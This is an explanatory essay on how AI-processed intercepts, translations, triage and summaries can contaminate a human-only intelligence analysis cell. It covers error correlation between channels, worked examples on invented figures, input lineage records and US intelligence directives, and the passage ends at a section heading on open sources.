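# AI-processed inputs to human-only intelligence analysis: tracing, testing and quarantining them

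## What a human-only channel is for, and how AI reaches it through its inputs

A human-only channel is a group of intelligence analysts who form and write their judgements without using AI tools themselves. An organisation whose other analysts use AI might keep such a group so that leaders in a crisis can get a second opinion from people who do not share a model's mistakes. But much of the material that reaches a modern analyst has already passed through software, which may have translated a phone call, picked it out from a few million others, or reduced a week of newspapers to a page. An AI system can in this way influence analysts who never use it, which is called indirect contamination.

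Nobody appears to have published a test of a human-only group given AI-processed material. The concern is inferred from related evidence, mainly the history of second-opinion groups and agencies' disclosures about how they process what they collect.

### Why keep one

Intelligence services wanted internal dissenters long before AI. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence failed to warn that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, although it had sufficient indicators, according to Brookings' *The fog of certainty*. Its analysts clung to the belief, which became known as "the concept", that the Arab states would not start a war they could not win. After the war, Israeli military intelligence set up a Devil's Advocate office, which Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* describes as a source of criticism of established positions. CIA director William Colby also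 proposed something similar after the war. Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* reports that his proposal led to no concrete decision at the time, but its lessons informed later efforts, including the Red Cell that the CIA created after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

A red cell is a group assigned to argue the adversary's side or to attack the main view, though usage varies. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, uses "red cell" for people who play the enemy and "red team" for people who probe their own side's reasoning. Gerber served on the red team at US Central Command in 2012 and 2013, when the command's planners assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The team disputed both assumptions. The planners acknowledged the objections but had no clear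 process for turning them into contingency plans and no duty to show them to decision-makers. Afghan forces collapsed in 2021, and Assad lasted until December 2024.

Gerber thinks AI makes this kind of challenge more necessary, because planning software can carry biases from its training data and produce confident answers from unchecked assumptions. This supports having a challenger, but doesn't yet show that the challenger should work without AI. Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* recommends pairing human experts with software that rapidly generates ways for an adversary to exploit a policy. If a leader lacks imagination, the mixed team is probably the better choice. A human-only channel addresses a narrower problem. When hundreds of analysts consult the same model, one fault can appear in all their drafts at once, and a red team that uses the model may well repeat it.

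A human-only channel should give leaders more confidence when it agrees with the AI-assisted staff and warn them when it disagrees. Suppose both groups conclude that no attack is coming. A leader may then hold that view with more confidence than either paper alone would justify, but only if the two groups would probably have gone wrong in different ways. If both relied on the same mistranslated message, the second paper adds only false confidence. Contaminated inputs do less damage to the value of dissent, because a group that reads the same faulty material as everyone else and still disagrees has found something in the reasoning worth questioning. The danger is mostly in agreement, which is also the result a busy leader will most welcome.

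Older forms of challenge, such as devil's advocacy, give little protection against faults in the inputs themselves. Leiden Security and Global Affairs defines devil's advocacy as offering alternative perspectives "based upon the same inputs". That was a sensible remedy for the failure of 1973, when analysts had the indicators but misread them.

### A fictional cell

In an invented case, a country's neighbour has called up reservists and is moving armoured brigades towards the border. The neighbour's government calls this an exercise. The country's leaders want to know whether to believe it or prepare for an attack. Their main assessment staff works with AI throughout. They also have a cell of five analysts who work without AI and write their own paper on the same question.

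Every morning the cell receives intercepts, reports on satellite imagery, summaries of the neighbour's press, and assessments by other offices. An intercept is a communication or other signal that a service captures without being a party to it. The press summaries draw on open sources, meaning material anybody can lawfully obtain, such as newspapers, broadcasts, social media posts and commercial satellite pictures. The five are all-source analysts, who combine every kind of reporting they can get instead of specialising in one.

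Nearly everything an analyst receives each morning is processed input, meaning that a person or machine has transcribed, translated, selected, summarised or interpreted it first. The original recording, message, image or document usually stays at an earlier stage of the process.

### From the sensor to the desk

Machines are used along this path because there is too much material for people to process alone. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, loosely estimates that getting through everything available would take millions of analysts. One phone call in the invented case shows what a model can do at each step.

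AI's path into the channel begins with collection tasking, when somebody decides which phones, radio frequencies and stretches of road to watch. A model can rank possible targets by what they have yielded before, or propose new ones from patterns of contact. Ewbank's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* describes a version of this for human spying, in which AI helps to identify people who might become sources. In the invented case, the list includes a quartermaster's phone but not a railway dispatcher's, and no later step can recover the dispatcher's calls if nobody recorded them.

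When the quartermaster calls a depot, a speech-recognition model transcribes the call in the original language, and another model may identify the speaker by voice. If the line is bad, the transcript is partly a guess, and the guessed words look the same as the rest.

The next step is translation, which may be done by a language model, a program trained on very large quantities of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to translate, summarise, answer questions and draft prose. Its translations usually read smoothly even when the meaning is wrong, so the style gives little warning of errors to an analyst who does not know the source language.

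Triage means sorting collected material into what someone will examine and what will be set aside. A model can give each call a score for likely relevance and pass on those above a cut-off. Suppose 40,000 calls are collected in a day and the cell has time to read 60 (both figures are invented). The quartermaster's call scores above the cut-off, so the model passes it on.

Sixty transcripts are still a lot to read on top of the press and the imagery, so a language model may condense them, perhaps into a single line about logistics traffic consistent with an exercise. Ewbank explains that the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses a language model to summarise large volumes of open-source material and lets users put questions to a chatbot. The material it summarises is itself the output of earlier AI-powered workflows.

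The path ends with the finished assessment, an analytic report written for decision-makers or other analysts. A language model can draft its main judgements, edit the prose and check the draft against the organisation's standards. In the invented case, another office uses a language model to write that the mobilisation is probably an exercise, and sends the assessment to the cell.

Imagery goes through similar steps, but the models mark and count vehicles instead of transcribing speech. The order of the steps also varies in practice. Triage can come before translation, and assessments shape later tasking. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes abandoning the sequence and running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time, each adapting to the others. If agencies do this, it will be much harder to establish where a model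 processed an item.

### What agencies have confirmed

American officials have confirmed this in outline but have given little detail. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, disclosed that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, reports that the projects covered data processing and language translation. Ellis also described plans for AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft key judgements and triage material in the coming years. Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, lists triage, translation and transcription among the agency's existing uses of AI.

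Officials at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, have been more tentative in public. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more". An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which is not an official statement, says the agency already uses language tools on intercepts in more than 90 languages.

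US intelligence agencies are clearly moving toward greater use of AI. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) referred to "our widespread adoption of AI" but did not name any processing steps. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the agencies to buy AI faster.

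In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) asserts that most all-source analysts already consume information that automated AI tools helped to collect or process. This is probably right, but it is an inference. Ellison, an academic at the University of Lancashire, works mainly from a 2019 consultancy report, a study by the US National Academies and a survey of open reporting, none of which measures how much of this information analysts receive. Someone setting up a real cell would have to find that out from inside.

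### Alteration, selection and framing

Even if an analyst never uses AI, it can influence them by changing what a text says (alteration), changing which texts reach them (selection), or supplying an interpretation before they have formed one (framing).

Alteration is the easiest to picture. In the invented case, the quartermaster tells the depot that the brigades will not hand back their live ammunition on the twelfth. Because the line crackles, the transcript omits the "not", and the translation repeats the mistake. The call now seems to describe an exercise with an end date. The main staff and the cell both read the altered sentence and cite it.

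AI can affect an analysis by selecting what people read, even if it doesn't change a word of the reports. Suppose that the neighbour's army has also asked civilian hospitals to clear beds and stock blood, which would be odd for an exercise. The service has recorded those calls, but its triage model was trained on years when hospital calls were irrelevant. It scores them low, and nobody in either group reads them. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) on AI in military operations argues that people may stay in place, but their part in the decision changes once systems begin to determine which options appear. The article contrasts this with earlier failures involving the Patriot air-defence missile, in which people could see the alternatives but gave the cues the wrong weight. Israel's failure in 1973 was closer to the Patriot kind, in which a stubborn analyst can still reweigh the evidence.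 Even a very good analyst can do little with hospital calls that never reach them.

Framing can influence analysts even when the facts are accurate and complete. The press summary arrives under the heading "Exercise coverage", and the other office's assessment opens with its conclusion, so the five analysts have a view to agree or disagree with before they have formed their own. According to War on the Rocks, "The AI already checked that" is among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre, because people stop evaluating the target and merely confirm that the system has done so. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error. A cell that avoids AI but relies on tidy summaries could presumably be affected in the same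 way.

AI can reach the cell by more than one route in a single step. A summary, for example, rewords its material, leaves most of it out and interprets the rest. The routes are worth distinguishing because they call for different checks. Comparing a text with its original can expose an alteration, but it cannot reveal a selection, which leaves the cell with nothing to compare, or undo the effect of having read someone else's answer first.

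Humans introduce these errors too. Translators drop negatives, clerks discard the wrong message, and editors write leading headlines. If both groups receive the same faulty human translation, they will share its error. AI mainly changes how widespread and how uniform the errors can be. Twenty translators will make different mistakes, but a single model can make the same kind of mistake in every intercept that contains a certain idiom, across all desks at once.

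### The people or the evidence

The cell finishes its paper, which agrees with the main staff that the mobilisation is an exercise, and sends it to the prime minister with "human-only" on the cover. The label is accurate for the five people in the cell but wrong for the material they relied on. A reader in a hurry may well assume it covers both, because the agreement would be reassuring only if it did.

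In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating both their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. In the prime minister's cell, humans still do the sense-making, but machines had already done much of the sensing before the cell began its work.

The organisation could try to make the stronger sense true with an input quarantine, which is a rule, enforced by staff and checks, that keeps specified kinds of AI-processed material out of the channel. But five people working only from originals, in a language that perhaps two of them know, would get through a small fraction of the day's calls and could miss the hospitals because they ran out of time. Anyone who sets up such a cell, or has to decide how much weight to give its agreement, therefore needs to settle whether "human-only" means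 just that people do the analysis or also that AI hasn't processed their evidence.

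## Defining and measuring independence between two channels

The cell's agreement with the main staff should reassure the prime minister only if the two tend to make mistakes on different occasions. Two groups can be separate in some respects but not others, so anyone who calls them independent should say in which respects.

### Judgement, evidence and selection

Two channels have independence of judgement when each reaches its conclusion without the other's drafts, opinions or tools. The fictional cell mostly has this independence, but loses some whenever its analysts read another office's assessment before reaching their own conclusions.

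Independence of evidence means that the channels rely on different material, or at least on versions of the same material processed by different people or machines. The cell and the main staff lack this independence for the quartermaster's call because both read the transcript with the missing "not". If a linguist in the cell had listened to the recording instead, the two groups would still have relied on the same call, but they would not have shared the transcription error.

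Independence of selection concerns how each channel's material was chosen. Suppose the cell retranslated all sixty of its daily intercepts from the recordings. This would remove the machine's translation errors, but the cell would still know nothing about the hospitals, because one triage model had filtered out those calls for both groups. This kind of independence is the easiest to overlook because nothing in the sixty intercepts looks wrong.

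Separating the two groups only prevents them from influencing each other's judgement. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent just because the voters don't influence one another. Even in a secret ballot, voters who heard the same witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room may still lean the same way. A translation model that serves both the cell and the main staff is a shared cause of this kind, and separating the groups doesn't remove it.

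### Errors that are independent given the truth

Two good channels ought to agree most of the time, because both are following the same facts, so agreement alone is no sign of dependence. The useful test holds the true answer fixed. Say that an attack really is coming. The channels' errors are independent if learning that the main staff have missed it leaves the cell's chance of missing it unchanged. In symbols,

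P(both wrong | truth) = P(staff wrong | truth) × P(cell wrong | truth),

and the same must hold when the truth is that no attack is coming.

The old arguments for trusting many jurors or witnesses over one depend on this condition. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if jurors are each more often right than wrong, and err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, point to a similar intuition about courts, that one witness may well be mistaken but twenty who say the same thing may not be. They use diagrams of what causes each opinion to work out when such reasoning holds. If the facts of the case are the only cause the opinions share, the opinions are independent once the facts are fixed. Any other common cause can make them dependent, and their example is sunny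 weather that makes jurors lenient. Even if we already know whether the defendant is guilty, one juror's vote of "innocent" makes it more likely that the sun was out, and so that the next juror will vote the same way. In the cell's case, the faulty transcript is a common cause of this kind.

A group whose members all share the same evidence "cannot beat the facts", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, its majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually less than 1.

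Separate evidence doesn't guarantee independent errors either, but the dependence can be helpful. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an intelligence agency that assigns a different agent to watch each of two people, who will hold a conspiratorial meeting only if both leave home at noon. Suppose no meeting takes place but the first agent expected one. The first suspect must have gone out, so the second must have stayed in, and the second agent probably got the answer right. The agents therefore tend to err on different occasions, which is better than independence. An organisation that divided its sources between two channels might get some of this benefit, but each channel would have fewer sources.

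### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, two channels use the same processed input to judge whether a mobilisation is an exercise or preparation for an attack. The input is wrong 10% of the time, and when it is, both channels give the wrong answer. When the input is right, each channel still errs 10% of the time, independently of the other.

Each channel is therefore wrong on 19% of questions, because the bad input causes errors on 10% and the channel errs on a tenth of the remaining 90%. Both are wrong together on 10.9% of questions, 10% because of the bad input and 0.9% by coincidence (90% × 10% × 10%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 3.6% of questions (19% × 19%).

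The prime minister can see whether the papers agree, but not which are wrong. On a yes/no question, two wrong channels always agree. The channels agree on the right answer 72.9% of the time and on the wrong one 10.9% of the time, so 13% of their agreements are mistaken. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 5.2%. A single paper would have left the prime minister with a 19% chance of being wrong, so the cell's paper has improved on that, but by much less than its cover suggests.

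The loss is clearer in odds. For someone who initially thought attack and exercise equally likely, the main staff's verdict of "exercise" makes an exercise about 4.3 times as likely as an attack. Agreement from an independent cell would multiply those odds by 4.3 again, but this cell's agreement multiplies them by only 1.6. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the habit of treating overlapping sources as separate corroboration "correlation neglect". In its model, a person with this habit counts the overlap twice when combining their own evidence with an AI's signal. The resulting extra loss grows with the overlap and is zero when there is none.

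Error correlation measures how much more often two channels are wrong together than chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is no link and 1 is complete overlap. Here joint errors exceed chance by 7.3 percentage points (10.9 minus 3.6). If the channels were always wrong together, the excess would be 15.4 points (19 minus 3.6). Dividing 7.3 by 15.4 gives a correlation of 0.47.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of channels, n/(1+(n−1)r), where n is the number of channels and r is their average error correlation. Two channels with a correlation of 0.47 count as about 1.4. More channels of the same kind would help little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.1 here.

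Unanimity among many such channels can be less reliable than agreement between two. If five channels used this input and all agreed, they would be wrong 16% of the time, because a bad input always produces unanimity while ordinary slips usually break it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates how correlation raises the risk of a shared error. Fourteen independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, would all be wrong about five times in a hundred million. A correlation of 0.2 in the hidden factors behind their answers raises that to about 0.05%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to about 1.5%.

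Now suppose the cell catches a third of the bad inputs and answers correctly when it does, while the main staff catch none.

| Invented case | Both wrong | Both right | Agreements that are mistaken | Error correlation | Effective channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong 19% of the time, independently | 3.6% | 65.6% | 5.2% | 0 | 2 |
| Shared input misleads both | 10.9% | 72.9% | 13.0% | 0.47 | 1.4 |
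| Cell catches a third of bad inputs | 7.6% | 72.9% | 9.4% | 0.32 | 1.5 |

If the cell catches a third of the faults, mistaken agreement falls from 13% to about 9.4%. Disagreement also becomes more informative, because the cell is right in about 59% of disagreements, compared with half when neither channel catches any faults. Unaided judgement therefore has value even on shared inputs, and an organisation that can't afford a quarantine may still have good reason to keep the cell. How much value it has depends on what share of the faults analysts can actually catch, which may be well below a third or even zero.

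### What later steps cannot restore

A theorem called the data processing inequality shows that later processing cannot restore information that an earlier step removed, which limits what anyone working only from the processed version can catch. If a transcript depends only on a recording, and a summary depends only on the transcript, the summary cannot contain more information about the recording than the transcript does. In symbols, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where X is the recording, Y the transcript, Z the summary, and I the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

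The theorem applies to people as much as to software. Once the transcription model has dropped the "not", a brilliant analyst with only the transcript is in the same position as a mediocre one. Neither a better translator nor a second summary from another company's model will help. Processing can still be worthwhile, since a one-page digest may be more useful to a tired reader than sixty transcripts, but it can't add any information about what the quartermaster said.

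But the theorem assumes a strict chain, in which each step receives only the output of the one before. Analysts usually have information from outside the chain. One member of the cell may have seen satellite pictures of lorries carrying ammunition towards the border on the day the brigades were supposedly due to hand it in. Another may know that this army collects ammunition only after the troops are back in barracks. Neither can recover the missing word from the transcript, but both can see that something is wrong and ask for the recording.

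Knowing how an input was made also helps, but less. An analyst who knows that the transcription model drops negatives on bad lines can't tell whether it dropped one from a particular sentence, but can reasonably give that sentence less weight.

This affects who should staff the cell. Five generalists who read the same sixty transcripts as the main staff, and know little beyond them, will catch few faults however carefully they think. Long experience of the neighbour's army, knowledge of the language and access to some unprocessed reporting each give the cell a way to notice errors. The missing hospital calls are harder to detect, because nothing in the transcripts could contradict what the cell knows. Someone must already expect an army preparing for war to clear hospital beds, and wonder why nobody in the transcripts mentions it.

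### What related evidence suggests

Nobody has published a correlation between the errors of an intelligence cell and those of an AI-assisted staff. The nearest measurements come from other tasks, and they suggest that asking a second AI model is a poor way to get an independent opinion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Three leading models from different companies, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

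Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Models' errors seem to resemble each other more than they resemble people's. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 lay participants and four models to distinguish real from AI-generated photographs of the kind used in civil disputes. The models' errors were strongly correlated with each other and largely uncorrelated with the humans'. The humans were right only 65% of the time, so making different errors from the models did not make them reliable.

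Forecasting studies support the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) found a correlation of 0.22 between people's errors and a model's when both predicted the results of social-science experiments. On a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96, but this figure deserves little weight because the human forecasts scored about twice as badly as answering 50% every time would have.

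*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of three older models on 568 questions, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Such correlations need careful interpretation because they partly reflect outcomes that surprised everyone. For example, two forecasters who both say 50% have identical errors whatever happens, though neither has made a mistake.

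In these comparisons, people mostly judged the material for themselves. A cell that reads what a model has translated and selected should make errors more like the model's, but nobody has measured how much more.

Working without AI doesn't make people independent of each other either. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), unaided participants were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. Independent errors would have given a majority-vote accuracy of 75.6%. AI assistance during the task reduced the errors participants had in common. A good tool can evidently remove a mistake that many people would otherwise make, so an organisation shouldn't assume that every AI-processed input raises the error correlation.

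### Measuring it on past questions

To measure the correlation between two real channels, an organisation needs questions that both have answered separately and whose true answers it now knows. It marks each answer right or wrong and counts the four possible outcomes. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that out of 200 questions both channels were right on 146, both were wrong on 22, only the staff were wrong on 16 and only the cell was wrong on 16. Each channel was then wrong on 38 questions and right on 162. The correlation, called the phi coefficient for this kind of data, is (146 × 22 − 16 × 16) divided by (38 × 162), or 0.48. If the channels had different totals, the divisor would be the square root of the product of all four totals.

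Researchers who compare people with image-recognition software use a closely related measure called error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) set out. For two equally accurate channels, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets it as the share of answers that one channel would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the same pattern. In the worked example, the same pattern would result if the cell had copied the main staff's answer on 47% of questions.

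Jury research has a similar model, in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with some probability, and Karge's *Bridging Dependence* (2026) translates it into ordinary correlations. It is impossible to tell from the correlation alone whether two channels agree because one copied the other, because they shared an input, or because the questions were so hard that everyone got them wrong. The prime minister should discount agreement by the same amount whatever the cause, but whoever has to fix the problem needs to know the cause.

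Both measures are hard to interpret when one channel is much more accurate than the other. If the cell errs on 30% of questions and the staff on 10%, phi can't exceed 0.51 even if the cell repeats all the staff's mistakes. Reporting the four counts as well as the correlation is safer.

An average across questions can also hide dependence on the ones that matter most. Two channels might be nearly independent on imagery but almost identical on questions that depend on intercepts. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors cluster in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority's decisions become less reliable. They also warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

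### How many questions it takes

Detecting a correlation of r takes roughly 7.85/r² questions, if the test is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (its significance level). About 35 questions are enough to detect a correlation of 0.47, but a correlation of 0.2 needs nearly 200. With 20 questions, the chance of detecting even 0.47 is only slightly better than even, so a small trial that finds no dependence is weak evidence of independence.

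Spiro had this problem when testing whether the models' biases had spread to a community of human forecasters. The study found no clear effect, but with 179 questions it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

Detecting a correlation is also much easier than measuring it precisely. With 35 questions and each channel wrong 19% of the time, the evidence for dependence is only about four joint errors where chance would give one or two, so the margin of error on the correlation is more than 0.3 in either direction. Klein and colleagues found that the plausible range was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and recommend at least 1,000. They also advise choosing tasks that people get right about 75% of the time, and never more than 90%, because channels that rarely err leave few errors to compare.

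Real crises are too rare to provide samples this large. A cell that answers four well-defined questions a year would need about nine years to reach 35 and 50 years to reach 200, and by then its staff and the models around it would have changed many times. The true answer may also remain in dispute. If a country responds to a warning by putting its forces on alert and no attack comes, the warning may have been wrong, or the alert may have deterred the attack.

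Breaking a crisis into smaller questions, such as whether a certain brigade will leave barracks by Friday, produces more answers, but twenty questions that all depend on one transcript aren't twenty independent tests. Adding analysts doesn't increase the sample either, because five people who answer the same 40 questions have still been tested on only 40 questions. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, treating every judge's vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant result that disappeared when they counted each item once.

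An organisation can measure independence better with exercises, in which it takes old questions with known outcomes, runs the original recordings through the models it uses today, and has both channels answer without conferring. It has to choose questions that the analysts don't remember and that weren't in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the 568 forecasting questions as probably in the models' training data already.

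Exercise staff can also plant faults. If they remove a negative word from a random half of the transcripts, they can compare each channel's answers with and without the fault, which separates the effect of a bad input from that of a hard question. They can also directly test whether the cell catches a third of bad inputs. If the true rate is one third, forty planted faults would let them estimate it to within about 15 percentage points.

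To estimate how often real inputs are wrong, someone has to compare a sample of them with the originals, because planted faults don't measure this. With that error rate and the catch rate from the planted faults, the organisation can redo the worked example using its own figures. It should treat the catch rate as optimistic, because analysts in an exercise know that somebody may be trying to fool them and read more suspiciously than they do in routine work.

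## Tracing which inputs a machine has touched

An analyst will only think to check a transcript against its recording if they know a model wrote it, and they can only do so if they can find the recording. The five analysts in the invented cell usually don't know whether a model wrote a transcript or where its recording is. The English text on their screens looks much the same whether a linguist or a program produced it. They need a lineage record, a log of every processing step an item has passed through and who or what performed it.

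No agency appears to have published such a record for a human-only channel, so the cell would have to devise its own.

### Building the record

The first job is to list every feed. Someone other than the five analysts should do this, because it means reading a lot of machine output and questioning the people who run the machines. Intercepts, imagery reports, press summaries and other offices' assessments are easy to remember, but it is easier to miss feeds such as the archive's search tool, which ranks its results, or a shared map on which another unit's software updates the positions of the neighbour's brigades. Conversation can also be a feed, for example when a colleague from the main staff briefs the cell for ten minutes each morning after reading an AI summary.

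The record-keeper then takes a few real items from each feed and traces them from the analyst's desk back to their originals. Starting from the system's design documents would be quicker, but they describe the intended process, not necessarily the actual one. For the quartermaster's call, the record-keeper goes from an English text to a transcript in the original language, then to a recording. A summary can have many originals, since one line about logistics traffic may rest on sixty transcripts, each with its own recording. A trace is complete when the record-keeper has the original or has learned that nobody kept it.

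Each step an input passes through gets an entry with the date, what went in, what came out, and the person or tool responsible. For a tool, the entry also needs the version and any prompt or cut-off score, since a supplier can replace a model without changing how the feed looks. The entry should state whether a person compared the output with the input, which is a stronger check than reading the output alone. It should also give the evidence for these details; a log the system wrote at the time is better evidence than a colleague's recollection.

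Some steps will remain unknown. A partner country's service, for example, may decline to say how it translated a report. The record-keeper should mark such steps "unknown" rather than leave them blank, because readers will take a blank to mean that no machine was involved. When it estimates independence, the cell should treat unknown steps as machine steps until someone shows otherwise. This is pessimistic, but assuming that no machine was involved would reward offices for not answering.

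A few entries from the invented cell's record might look like this.

| Item | Step | Who or what did it | Human check against the input | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartermaster's call | Transcription | Speech model, version 4.2 | None | System log |
| Quartermaster's call | Translation | Language model, version unknown | None | Note on the transcript |
| Quartermaster's call | Triage | Relevance model, ranked 31st of 40,000 | None | System log |
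| Tank count at a railhead | Reading the image | Vision model | An analyst recounted | Label and analyst's initials |
| Press summary | Selection and summary | Language model | An editor read the summary but not the articles | Interview with the editor |
| Partner's report on fuel | Translation | Unknown | Unknown | Partner did not answer |

These entries show that a model wrote the transcript and that nobody has listened to the call. They don't show that the transcript is missing a "not", but an analyst who wants to rely on that sentence will know which recording to check. A human editor checked the press summary, but an editor who hasn't read the articles can catch little besides clumsy English.

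Selection needs another kind of entry, because the hospital calls never reached the cell and there is no item to attach a log to. The record-keeper can log each triage run as a whole, with the model, the cut-off, and the number of calls in and out. The cell can't find the hospital calls from an entry of "40,000 in, 60 out", but it can see that there are 39,940 calls it hasn't seen.

Doing all this by hand would overwhelm a small cell. Sixty intercepts a day with five steps each make 300 entries, which take ten hours at two minutes an entry. The cell can instead keep one standing description of each feed, revise it when a tool changes, and trace individual items only when its main judgement depends on them. Most of the work disappears if the tools write the entries automatically, and a service that builds or buys its own tools should require this.

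### How exposure accumulates

Even a service that uses AI sparingly will deliver few items that no model has touched. Suppose that an item goes through five steps and that each has an independent 30% chance of involving a model (these figures are invented). The chance that the item arrives untouched is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. About five items in six would therefore have had some machine processing, even though people still do 70% of the work at every step. For half the items to arrive untouched, the chance at each step would have to fall to about 13%.

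A report that combines several items is less likely to be free of model processing. If a paragraph in another office's assessment relies on three such items, the chance that no model touched any of them is about 0.5%.

Real steps are unlikely to be independent. A foreign-language intercept may go through a model at nearly every stage, while a diplomat's cable written in the analysts' own language may not go through one at all. If the same 30% of items went through a model at all five steps, 70% would arrive untouched, although the average number of machine steps per item would still be 1.5. If those touched items all came from one feed, the cell could refuse that feed and keep most of its reading. But if machine processing were scattered across items, refusing every touched item would leave the cell with a sixth of its material. Overall usage rates don't show which is the case, so somebody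 has to trace actual items.

The arithmetic also treats "touched" as a yes-or-no matter, which is too crude when a model does the triage. If a model scores every call, it has touched every intercept, even one that a linguist later transcribed and translated by hand. An entry such as "selected by a model, translated by a person" is much more informative, because it shows the analyst that the wording is probably sound but the selection is still in question.

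Exposure also doesn't mean error. If each machine step distorts 2% of the items it handles, only about 3% of the items in the example reach the cell distorted by a machine, though a model has touched 83% of them. One bad transcription model could do more harm than four good tools combined. The record is therefore mainly useful for showing which steps to test.

### What American rules make agencies write down

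The United States publishes many of its rules on intelligence analysis, which give some idea of how much lineage a cell could obtain without asking for anything new. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issues these rules as numbered Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists January 2015 as the date for both ICD 203, on analytic standards, and ICD 206, on sourcing.

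ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. An analyst who knows that a translation is rough should say so, but can't report that a machine produced it without knowing that.

ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, is more specific. Whenever a judgement depends on a source, the analyst must add an endnote giving the source's originator, date and classification, an identifier for retrieving it, and usually its title. The analyst must also describe the source's quality where that bears on the judgement. A record-keeper could use these notes to find the report the analyst read, but there is no required field for who or what translated, selected or summarised it. An analyst may mention this when describing the source's quality, but the directive doesn't specifically require it.

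The directive tells analysts to cite the most original source that presents the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis". For someone who can't read the neighbour's language, that form is the translation, so an endnote can lead only to a source two steps removed from the recording. If urgency makes full sourcing infeasible, an agency may also issue a report without it and has up to 30 days to reissue the report with the sources added. In the invented case, the prime minister would probably have acted before the report was reissued.

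ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505, 2025) comes closest to requiring a lineage record. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when data was "produced or substantially influenced" by the intelligence community's AI. They must also keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", and enter each of their models in a central registry. The registry lists models but not their outputs, so a record-keeper would still need a log or a label to learn which model produced a particular transcript.

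But the duty to tell recipients has gaps. Agencies may skip the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Most of the directive, including this duty, doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same lawful terms as everyone else, so a translation from a free website could arrive without notice. The duty also seems not to cover a foreign partner's own tools. People could disagree about whether "substantially" covers a model that only tidied the grammar. And because the duty concerns data that someone receives, the cell gets no notice of the hospital calls that a model set aside.

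These rules may also have changed. ODNI amended ICD 505 after the January 2025 change of administration, and its archived index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, carries a notice that the community's policies are under review.

### Open sources and the December 2024 standard

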